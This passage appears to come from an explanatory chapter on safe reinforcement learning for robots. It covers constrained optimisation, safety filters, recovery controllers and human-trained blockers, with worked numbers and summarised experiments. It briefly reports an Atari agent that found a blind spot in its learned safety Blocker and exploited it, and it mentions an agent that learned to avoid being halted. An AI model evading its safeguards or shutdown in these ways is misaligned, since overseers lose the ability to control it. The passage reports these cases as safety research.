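The most common solution is to let the algorithm adjust the penalty during training. It replaces the constrained problem with this one:

maximise over π, and minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. To see why the two problems have the same solution, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize the expression. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive, and the opponent can make the expression arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the most reward among those that stay within the limit.

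In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy using the reward minus λ times the cost. Then it adjusts λ. The slope of the expression with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so going downhill means adding a small multiple of J_C − d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The number η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit d is 25 unsafe steps per episode, η is 0.02, and λ starts at 0.5. If the robot averages 75 unsafe steps, λ rises to 0.5 + 0.02 × (75 − 25) = 1.5. Each unsafe step now subtracts 1.5 points from the reward, so training makes the policy more cautious. If the average then falls to 15, λ drops to 1.5 + 0.02 × (15 − 25) = 1.3, and the robot can take slightly more risk.

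The designers no longer have to guess the penalty, but λ rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. Suppose the robot finds a fast, unsafe gait that only a λ of 5 would discourage. If λ is still 0.5 and the cost stays at 75 unsafe steps per episode, λ takes five updates to reach 5. With 30 episodes between updates, the robot takes 11,250 unsafe steps during that time, three times as many as the limit allows.

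Similarly, when Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with this method, its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. They also trained a simpler robot with λ starting at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. The method guarantees a safe policy only once both the policy and λ have settled.

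The cost also tends to swing back and forth, because λ reflects past violations as well as current ones. λ can stay high long after the cost has fallen below the limit, then drop until the cost exceeds the limit again. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a comparison published with a software library for constrained RL, reports large fluctuations of this kind. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes a small change that damps them by making the penalty respond directly to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess. If each unit of current excess counts for an extra 0.01, the penalty in the example above still can't respond before the first bad batch, but it reaches 2.0 instead of 1.5 after that batch and falls to 1.2 instead of 1.3 after the good one.

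### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, not just the last one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts how much each change to the policy would raise the cost and rejects changes that would exceed the limit. It can't measure the new policy's cost without running it, so it estimates that cost from the situations the current policy gets into. This works as long as the two policies behave similarly, so CPO also limits how much the policy can change at once.

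Even this version of the problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large neural network, as *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer method, explains. CPO therefore solves a simplified one:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Δ is the change to the network's parameters. The lists g and b contain the rates at which reward and cost rise with each parameter, and c is the current average cost minus the limit. H describes how strongly a change in the parameters alters the robot's behaviour, and δ is the largest alteration allowed. Each update has four stages:

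1. The robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm estimates g, b, c and H from the results.
2. The algorithm solves the simplified problem, which also gives it a fresh penalty for this update.
3. If no allowed change would bring the predicted cost within the limit, it ignores the reward and simply reduces the cost.
4. It checks the proposed change against the data and shrinks it until the estimates satisfy the constraint.

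The simplified problem approximates cost as a linear function of the change in policy. Suppose the robot averages 20 unsafe steps, the limit is 25, and the cost currently rises by 10 for each unit of change. CPO will accept a change of half a unit, because the predicted average is then 25. If the cost actually curves upward and rises by 8 instead of 5, the next policy averages 28 unsafe steps, and nobody finds out until the robot has taken them.

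Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how large such an overshoot can be, provided that CPO solves the original problem rather than the simplified one. The next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any one state could be expected to change later costs. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the policy could exceed the limit by 140. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so the guarantee is empty. With ε = 0.01, the possible excess is 14, which might be useful for scuffed parts but not for injuries.

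CPO did much better in simulation than this bound suggests. It kept a point-like robot's cost almost exactly at the limit, and it was more consistent than the Lagrangian method with four-legged and humanoid robots. For most of the robots, Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, Safety Gym provided a harder test. Ray and colleagues built three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot had to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it also had to avoid forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changed at the start of every episode, so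 a robot couldn't memorise a safe route.

Each algorithm was trained three times in each of 18 settings, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table gives the average reward, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training, as measured at the end of training. Each is shown as a multiple of the result for PPO, which, like TRPO, is a standard unconstrained algorithm.

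| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the cost limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian method nearly eliminated the excess by the end of training, and over the whole of training it cut unsafe steps by about three-quarters. It also reduced the robots' reward by at least two-thirds. Doggo lost almost all of its reward, earning zero with the Lagrangian version of PPO and 5% of the normal level with the Lagrangian version of TRPO. Doggo could learn to walk well without constraints, so the difficulty was in learning to walk safely. A low cost is a good result only if the robot also does its task, because a robot that hardly does anything can easily stay within a cost limit.

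CPO missed the limit in nearly every setting, the opposite of what Achiam and colleagues had found in 2017. Ray and colleagues attributed this to the algorithm's approximations and inferred that their settings were harder. They had left out the extra penalty for predicted danger, which may have made CPO look somewhat worse. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, and Ray and colleagues warned that better tuning might have improved any of the algorithms. But the results show that a proof about an idealised algorithm may be a poor guide to how the practical version behaves.

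### What fits under an average

A robot that never exceeded Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode could still take many unsafe steps during training. Point and Car each trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so each could take 250,000 unsafe steps within the limit. Doggo trained ten times as long and could take 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

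Training also tends to favour policies that use up whatever the limit allows. The careful and hasty policies for seating a memory card average 0.01 and 0.5 collisions per episode. Under a limit of 0.05, an arm can use the hasty policy in 8% of its attempts and the careful one in the rest. It then averages just under 0.05 collisions and seats slightly more cards than it would by always being careful, so training favours the mixture. Designers should set the limit at a level they would accept, because the robot will probably get close to it.

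An average also hides how the harm is spread. Imagine one robot that makes a single step of forbidden contact in 10% of episodes, and another that makes 100 such steps in one episode out of 1,000. Both average 0.1. Designers can tell them apart by limiting something else:

- The chance of any contact in an episode is 10% for the first robot and 0.1% for the second, so a limit on this chance favours the second.
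- The average over the worst 1% of episodes is 1 step for the first robot and 10 for the second, so a limit on this average favours the first.

Frequent light touches may be better or worse than rare long ones, and the designers have to decide which they care about.

None of these measures handles catastrophes well. Designers can assign a far higher cost to a crushed hand than to a scratched vase, but the algorithm has to estimate the average cost from a limited number of episodes. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of maiming someone, a batch of 30 episodes will contain no such accident 97% of the time. The measured cost is then zero, λ falls, and the policy becomes riskier.

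Setting d to zero doesn't solve the problem. The Lagrangian update can then only raise λ, so after enough minor incidents the robot may become too cautious to work. And λ still doesn't rise until after the first accident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the Lagrangian method with a hard safety filter, which blocks a dangerous action before the robot takes it. It also says that physical systems often need further safeguards during training and deployment.

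### A constraint on a real robot

Researchers at Google and Georgia Tech tried the Lagrangian method on a physical robot in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. They trained Minitaur, the same 7 kg four-legged model that Haarnoja and colleagues had used, with body-tilt limits of 15 degrees forward or backward and 30 degrees sideways. The algorithm required the margin before the nearer limit to be at least zero on average.

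A limit on the average doesn't rule out falls. Suppose the robot is 5 degrees within its pitch limit at a given moment in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth it pitches forward by 45 degrees, 30 beyond the limit. The average margin is still 1.5 degrees, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

The robot learned to walk forward and backward in about an hour and a half. It needed no human help in two of three runs on flat ground, and in the third a person freed it from a corner twice. Haarnoja and colleagues' earlier method had required hundreds of interventions in a single run. Training was harder on a soft mattress, where it took 5.5 hours, and on doormats with crevices, where it took 4.5 hours. On these surfaces, a person had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times.

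Most of this saving probably came from other parts of the system. The robot practised walking toward whichever end of the training area was farther away, so it rarely left the area, and a hand-written program stood it up after a fall. A filter also smoothed its movements to protect the motors.

The researchers isolated the effect of the constraint in a simulator, where they could let the robot fall as often as necessary. It fell about 40 times with the constraint and more than 100 times with no penalty for tilting. With the best fixed penalty, it fell even less often than with the constraint. But the constraint prevented more than half of the falls without any tuning, which is valuable because nobody can test a whole range of penalties on a real robot without breaking it. Forty falls are acceptable for a 7 kg robot but would be far too many for a 70 kg humanoid with someone standing next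 to it.

### Bounds that hold throughout training

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that comes closer to setting a limit during learning. The method starts from the policy change that would increase the reward fastest, then finds the nearest change that obeys a rule about cost. If the policy is within its cost limit, an update may use at most a fixed share of the remaining room. If the policy is over the limit, the update must remove at least that share of the excess.

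For example, with a share of 20%, a policy that is 5 units under the limit can move to 4 under, then 3.2, and never cross it. A policy that starts 50 over must come down to 40 over, then 32, and after ten updates it is about 5 over. The rule also requires a safety margin that grows with the square of the change, to allow for the curvature that CPO's straight-line prediction leaves out.

This would work perfectly if the algorithm knew the exact costs. It only has estimates, so Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker result: with high probability, any excess over the limit stays below a bound made up of the estimates' systematic error and a sampling error that shrinks as the robot makes more attempts between updates. The bound holds throughout training only if the first policy is safe. Otherwise, the excess shrinks toward the bound as training proceeds, so the start of training is the most dangerous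 part.

A safe first policy is easy to find for an arm bolted to a table, because the arm won't hit anyone if it doesn't move. But a humanoid robot whose policy has random parameters falls over, because it has to learn even to stand still. Designers could teach it to stand in a simulator, then use the new method to keep it safe while it improves in the real world.

Mestres and colleagues haven't tried this yet. They did all the training in simulators, then ran the policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further learning. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture. The drone flew between targets and avoided obstacles, including some that moved toward it. In simulation, the humanoid policies broke the safety limits much less often than policies trained with ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, the method was safer than both CPO and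 the Lagrangian version of PPO. A well-chosen fixed penalty again did about as well, but the right penalty varied greatly from task to task.

The proof also requires far more data than any robot could collect. Suppose designers train a network with 100,000 parameters for 1,000 updates and want 95% confidence and a sampling error of 0.05. If the proof's other constants are 1, they would need about 1.8 billion episodes per update. At ten seconds per episode, one robot would take almost 580 years to collect the data for a single update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet this requirement or some of the proof's other conditions, and that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. The low violation rates are therefore good evidence that the method works in those simulations, but the proof doesn't yet guarantee the safety of any of these robots.

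Their work does show how an average limit can control the chance of a single violation. The chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain any. The same reasoning gives no assurance for Safety Gym's limit of 25. Mestres and colleagues used a cost of this kind because training tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly. Even 5% is much too high for a serious injury, though, and a robot would need a vast number of episodes to confirm a limit of one in a million.

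### Are constraints just another kind of reward?

In an online discussion of Safety Gym, Hubinger suggested that constraints are mostly another way of stating the objective, "only specified slightly differently". If so, designers who use constraints are working more on defining the robot's goal than on making its exploration safe.

The mathematics largely supports this. Once λ has settled, the Lagrangian method trains on a reward with a fixed penalty, so ordinary RL with that penalty from the start could have produced much the same policy. The experiments with Minitaur and the G1 also support it, since a well-chosen penalty did as well as the constraint or better.

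Hubinger did allow for one difference. A robot sometimes explores because it helps with the current attempt, such as when an arm feels around for a slot. It also explores in ways that make the current attempt worse but provide data for later ones, such as when random noise knocks the arm off course. Training has to encourage this second kind of exploration deliberately, and such exploration can end in a real crash. Hubinger agreed that constraints also contribute to safe exploration to the extent that they limit this second kind.

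Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also described Safety Gym as a proposal to specify objectives through rewards and constraints. Shah saw the benefit of constraints as practical, because designers don't have to find the number that balances reward against safety. Shah also defended the field's usual definition of safe exploration as preventing accidental mistakes. Shah argued that this definition makes sense for tasks like training a self-driving car without a single collision, because engineers know what counts as a mistake and can use that knowledge to guide training. But Shah agreed with Hubinger that the definition doesn't make sense for powerful AI systems.

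Shah's practical advantage matters a lot for a robot that trains in the real world. Someone with a simulator can try 20 penalties and keep the best, so a constraint saves only computing time. With a physical robot, a constraint could avoid 19 training runs and all the accidents in them. But the method still has to find the penalty by letting the robot exceed the limit, so it suits harms that people can accept repeatedly, such as scratched parts or a small robot falling over.

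## What does blocking dangerous actions achieve?

Blocking can prevent some mistakes from ever happening, which a limit on average cost can't do. A blocker checks each command from the policy before the motors carry it out and replaces the dangerous ones. It can be a calculation based on a model of the robot, a second policy that gets the robot out of trouble, or a person at the controls. All three have prevented a lot of damage in experiments, but mostly of kinds that somebody had anticipated.

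### Filters calculated from a model of the robot

The designers of a safety filter first choose a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For a cart driving toward a wall, h can be the remaining distance. The filter has to stop h from falling below zero. A popular rule for this is the control barrier condition, which Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write as

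ḣ(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s))

Here, s is the state, u is the command, and ḣ is how fast h would change under that command. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The robot can therefore approach danger quickly when it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and can't cross the boundary.

The simplest α multiplies h by a constant λ. If λ is 2 per second, the cart's speed towards the wall in metres per second can be at most twice its distance from the wall in metres. The limit is 2 m/s from one metre away, 1 m/s from 50 cm and 2 cm/s from 1 cm. A cart that starts one metre away and always goes as fast as the rule allows never reaches the wall. It is 13.5 cm away after one second and 1.8 cm away after two.

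The filter picks the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the policy proposed. At 50 cm from the wall, it reduces a command of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s, but leaves a command of 0.6 m/s or a command to back away unchanged.

A real cart also needs room to brake, because its motors can't change its speed instantly. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a version of the rule that limits acceleration. For the cart, it would be

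a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²)d

where a is the acceleration toward the wall, v the speed toward it and d the distance. A larger λ lets the cart brake later, and a ζ above 1 makes it brake earlier. With λ = 4 and ζ = 1, a cart moving at 1 m/s has to slow down by at least 2 m/s² when it is 50 cm from the wall. If its brakes can manage only 0.8 m/s², it needs 62.5 cm to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter commands.

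Designers therefore have to choose a condition that keeps the robot safe at the moment and leaves it able to stay safe afterwards. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated arm playing air hockey was trained with a condition that did not ensure it could stay safe, and it broke its safety limits about as much as an arm trained by unconstrained RL.

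In July 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues published tests of their filter on two real robots. One was a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm running a policy that someone else had trained without safety constraints. In normal operation, the filter made no detectable difference to the arm's path. When the researchers started the arm from an unfamiliar pose, the unfiltered policy pushed a joint past its limit and the arm shut itself down. With the filter, every joint stayed within its limits.

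The other robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid. Its walking policy came from a training method that discourages violations, yet on the real robot it still broke safety limits 10.04 times per second. The filter reduced this to 0.80. A simple cap on torque should have achieved most of this 92% reduction, because the unfiltered policy exceeded torque limits 8.97 times per second. Violations of the joint speed limits fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and with another version of the filter they rose to 1.32.

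Both versions eliminated all violations in simulation, where the model of the robot was almost exact. The manufacturer's model of the real H1 was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model as well as they could and had a program continuously estimate the remaining errors from the robot's movements. They suspect this estimate lagged whenever a foot hit the ground.

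A filter can tolerate a model error if designers know how large it could be. Suppose the cart's real speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.1 m/s. With λ = 2, the cart can overshoot the boundary by at most 0.1/2 metres, or 5 cm, so the designers can put the boundary 5 cm in front of the wall. Muraccioli and colleagues prove a similar bound for joint speeds. Their bound doesn't apply when no command satisfies all the robot's limits, which sometimes happened when the simulated humanoid walked on rough ground.

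The filter also had no rule against falling over. In simulations of fast walking, every unfiltered trial ended with a joint past its limit or one part of the robot hitting another, typically after 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the robot fell in every trial, after about three seconds. The filter protects the joints, but it wouldn't protect someone standing next to the robot from a fall.

### Learning with a filter in place

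Muraccioli and colleagues filtered only finished policies. The best evidence from a real robot that was still learning comes from Liu and colleagues. Their method, ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), changes what the policy's commands mean so that every possible command is safe. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), by the method's developers, compares it to moving on the surface of a sphere, where a point that moves only along the surface can't leave it. For a limit such as the distance to a wall, ATACOM adds a variable that tracks how much room is left. As the room shrinks, the same command moves the robot toward the wall less and less.

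Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to teach a KUKA arm to score goals in air hockey. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table, mainly because the real arm and puck moved differently from the simulated ones. After 3,000 real attempts over about 24 hours, it scored 71% of the time. In tests during this training, the largest violation of any safety limit was close to zero. A second robot put the puck back after each attempt, so nobody had to reach into the arm's workspace.

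The violations can't be exactly zero, because a digital controller moves the arm in small steps. Suppose the arm's hand has to stay one metre from a pivot while moving at 1 m/s. At 50 commands per second, each command moves it 2 cm in a straight line, which takes it 0.2 mm too far from the pivot. At 100 commands per second, the error is 0.05 mm per step. ATACOM includes a correction that pulls the hand back so these errors don't build up.

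In a simulated version of the task with an accurate model, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the rate of 50 commands per second and to small errors in following the commands. When the model overestimated the arm's top speed, the arm generally broke its limits more often, because it couldn't carry out some of the commands the filter relied on. Underestimating the speed was safer, but the arm then hit the puck more slowly.

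These errors are small compared with what can go wrong when something else in the workspace moves. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues had a robot cross an area with ten obstacles circling at up to the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of attempts when the filter had the obstacles' exact speeds, 64% when the filter had to estimate the speeds from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. People move less regularly than these obstacles, so a filter that has to protect them may do worse.

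A robot can also reach a dangerous situation through steps that are each safe on their own. Robohub gives the example of an animal that avoids each predator individually until the group has surrounded it. Similarly, a mobile robot could back away from one person after another and end up in a corner, with no safe move left when the next person arrives.

### Recovery policies

Robots that balance need a different kind of blocker, because stopping the motors makes them fall. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 with two controllers in a project based mostly at Google. The learner tried to improve at a task, and a recovery controller did nothing but return the robot to a stable stance. The recovery controller took over as soon as any of these things happened:

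- The body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It tilted more than 15 degrees in any direction.
- It moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- It rolled sideways faster than about 29 degrees per second.

The researchers based these thresholds on a theory of where a robot must step to keep from falling, then adjusted the thresholds by running a random policy on the real robot.

If the recovery controller hands back control as soon as the robot is just inside the thresholds, the learner may cross them again immediately. The full method uses a simplified physical model to predict what the learner would do next, and hands back control only if the robot would stay clear of the thresholds. This took too much computation for the real robot, where the recovery controller instead kept control for one second each time.

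| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps controlled by the recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% by the end |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first batch |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% by the end |

The learner lost a point for every step on which the recovery controller was active, which encouraged it to avoid situations that needed recovery. Starting from random parameters, it learned both walking tasks without falling, whereas similar robots in earlier experiments fell over while learning to walk. The lower-energy gait cut consumption by 34%.

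The balancing task shows the limits of the approach. The learner had practised it in simulation, but by the end of real-world training it still controlled only about a third of the steps. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls. A recovery controller can prevent a fall only while the robot can still regain its balance, and a robot standing on two legs easily tips past that point.

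Recovery policies can also help arms that handle fragile objects. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to push fragile objects without hitting a wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and play a simple form of soccer. Before the real-world training, they gave it demonstrations of how to do the task, how it can go wrong, and how to escape when it is about to go wrong. A neural network learned to predict the risk of failure over the next few steps. Whenever the predicted risk was too high, a recovery policy chose the action instead.

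This reduced the failures that needed a person's help by 73.1% on average, and the arm performed 11.3% better. That would be an excellent result if failures only broke cups, but about a quarter of them still happened, which is far too many if a failure means a crushed hand. Li and colleagues also prove that the method should improve learning, but their proof assumes that the recovery policy nearly always finds a safe action and that safe actions are better for the task on average. The second assumption often fails when rushing improves performance, as it does for an arm that can seat more memory cards by risking collisions.

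### A person who blocks, and a program that takes over

A person can recognise many dangers that nobody has turned into a formula. Saunders and colleagues tested how far this could take a learning agent in their three Atari games. Besides letting the paddle get too low in Pong, the catastrophes were shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders and dying on the first level in Road Runner. An agent with no supervision caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The supervised agents trained in three stages:

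1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched the agent play a slowed-down version of the game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learned from these decisions to predict which actions the person would have blocked.
3. The Blocker took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at its usual speed.

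A missed catastrophe is much worse than an unnecessary block. Saunders and colleagues recommend making the Blocker extremely cautious at first, so that it blocks many harmless actions, and relaxing it gradually until the agent can learn.

The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at the lower rate an agent still dies 1,000 times in ten million frames.

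Penalties without blocking had failed because of forgetting. Saunders and colleagues confirmed this by counting how often a Pong agent tried to enter the forbidden zone while the Blocker was active. An agent that had mastered the game still tried about 12 times per 1,000 episodes. When they turned off learning, it tried three times. When they also made it always choose its preferred action instead of picking partly at random, it never tried. When they removed the randomness but left learning on, it tried 79 times. Continued learning was therefore the main problem, so any robot that keeps learning while it works would need its blocker on permanently.

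### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner was harder than the other games partly because an agent could gain points by dying at the right moment. It would then repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. This position looked unlike the examples in the Blocker's training data, so the Blocker failed to prevent the deaths. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

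This agent found the gap by trial and error, much as the grid-world agent learned to press a button to avoid being halted. Finding it required no knowledge of the Blocker. A robot arm rewarded for speed could find gaps in a learned blocker the same way, for instance by approaching a person's hand from an angle that its camera had rarely recorded.

Saunders and colleagues fixed the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 frames of training data, then retraining it. This reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Researchers can wait for a blocker to fail in a game before fixing it, but on a real robot the first failure might cause an injury.

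These catastrophes were also fairly easy to prevent, because the player could avoid each one at the last moment. In Pong, the supervisor only had to move the paddle up when it got too low. Preventing the agent from losing a point would have been much harder, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. Driving includes both kinds of danger. A supervisor can brake for a pedestrian ahead, but may not be able to save a car that has entered an icy bend too fast.

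### How much work the supervisor has to do

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's working time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one action, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of actions the person must check for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

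Supervision takes much longer when the agent is already fairly safe. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of nonstop watching, even though the danger is very simple. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervision would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a more complicated game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms.

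An arm already trained in simulation has the same problem. If it proposes one dangerous action in 100,000 and makes ten decisions per second, collecting 120 examples of dangerous actions would take 333 hours of operation, or more than eight 40-hour weeks, even if the supervisor could keep up.

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the supervisor's work. An agent could look for catastrophes early to provide examples quickly, though on a physical robot this would be safe only with a very reliable supervisor. A program could call the supervisor only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. But the program must never miss a new kind of danger, which is close to the problem the supervisor was there to solve.

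### Human intervention on real robots

People now routinely intervene when robot arms learn by RL, though usually to help with the task rather than to prevent disasters. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a UR7e arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, the method Luo and colleagues used for memory cards, a person controlled the arm for 54% of the training steps, and the trained policies succeeded 84% of the time.

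Lin and colleagues replaced most of this help with two programs. One steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration. The other carries out preprogrammed, task-specific movements, such as opening the gripper and trying again after it has closed on nothing. A neural network learns when to use each program and when to let the policy control the arm. It also regularly lets the policy work alone for a while, because with constant help the policy gets little practice and nobody can tell how good it has become.

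The person's share of the steps fell to 0.77%, and average success rose to 90%. The arm still had help from a person or a program for 56% of the steps, about as much as before. AutoSERL, which replaces the person with fixed rules based on one demonstration, did worse here than in its own tests. It needed a person for 14% of the steps and succeeded 74% of the time.

A person still has to supervise training, even if they rarely intervene. Lin and colleagues kept someone ready to take over if the arm got into an unsafe state, which happened mostly early in training. On the longest task, which took 131 minutes, the person controlled the arm for only about 24 seconds, but someone had to be available throughout because nobody could know in advance when they would be needed. Someone who has had nothing to do for an hour may also react more slowly when they have to step in.

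### The cost of blocking too much

Critics of blocking often argue that it makes robots learn worse policies. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this needn't be true. They consider a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if the robot might no longer be able to stay safe forever afterwards. The core of the argument is short:

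- The best safe policy never takes an action that the filter would block, so it earns just as much reward with the filter as without it.
- Whatever a policy does through the filter is safe, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

The most reward a robot can earn with the filter is therefore the most it can earn safely. An RL algorithm that would normally find the best policy will find the best safe policy with the filter, and the robot never enters an unsafe state while learning. In simulated tests, Oh and colleagues recorded no safety violations during training, and the final policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

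The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts in a safe state, and that the rules governing the robot and its surroundings never change. A worn gripper or a person who changes behaviour breaks the last assumption. The robot must also keep the filter after training, because a policy that has always had its dangerous commands replaced may never have learned to avoid them. Such a policy could be very dangerous if someone switched the filter off to save time.

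Real filters usually block more actions than they have to. With λ = 2, the cart takes at least 2.3 seconds to get from one metre to one centimetre from the wall. With a more cautious λ of 0.5, it takes at least 9.2 seconds, which is too slow if the cart has to pick up a part beside the wall every five seconds. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the most cautious setting prevented a robot from reaching its target in time.

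Part of this drawback is easy to avoid. The original ATACOM weakens movements near a boundary even when they lead away from it, so a robot that gets close to danger has trouble leaving. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weakens only the movements toward the boundary. In simulation, robots trained this way learned faster, and violations stayed close to zero, though they were sometimes more frequent at the very start of training.

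For recovery policies, looking further ahead seems to be a better way to gain safety than intervening earlier. Yang and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of walking with the feet close together:

| Setting | Falls | Steps under recovery control | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal thresholds, predicting 0.16 seconds ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Normal thresholds, predicting 0.32 seconds ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
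| Strictest thresholds, predicting 0.16 seconds ahead | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

Doubling the prediction time reduced falls by 39% and reward by 9%, while the strictest thresholds reduced falls by only 18% and reward by 57%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the difference in reward is large. On the real robot, an older method with a learned danger detector took control for 75.6% of the first batch of steps, compared with 6.8% for Yang and colleagues' thresholds. The robot didn't fall with either method, so nearly all of the extra interventions were unnecessary.

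Unnecessary blocks still do much less harm than an injury. If each one wastes two seconds, a thousand of them take up about 33 minutes of a factory's time, which is well worth it to prevent one crushed hand. Overblocking becomes a serious problem when the robot can't learn its job at all, because its owner then has a strong reason to weaken the blocker or turn it off.

### What each blocker needs

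A filter needs a correct model of the robot and of whatever it might hit. Such a model is easier to build for an arm bolted to a table, because engineers can measure its joints, brakes and workspace in advance. But if the arm picks up a casting that the model doesn't include, it may take longer to stop than the filter calculates. People near the arm are even harder to model than the objects it picks up.

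A recovery policy can work with a much rougher model, but it needs a safe state that the robot can still reach. A small four-legged robot can usually put its feet down and stand still. A humanoid that has tipped too far can't regain its balance, so the recovery policy has to act while the robot can still take a step or lower itself to the floor. Sometimes the robot has no safe state within reach, for example when it has lifted a patient halfway out of bed.

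A human supervisor can block dangerous actions without a formula or a trained recovery policy, but needs enough time to react. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds to judge an action in Pong. A robot arm making ten decisions per second would take eight actions in that time. Engineers can slow down the arm, as the researchers slowed down the game, but they can't slow down a fall. Faster robots also leave the supervisor less time to react.

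Designers can combine these blockers, and probably should when a strong robot works near people. The combination is safest if the blockers don't all depend on the same information. If a filter and a recovery policy share one camera, both can miss a hand hidden behind a workpiece, but a supervisor on the other side of the table may see it in time to stop a slow arm.

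## Why might these safeguards weaken as capability grows?

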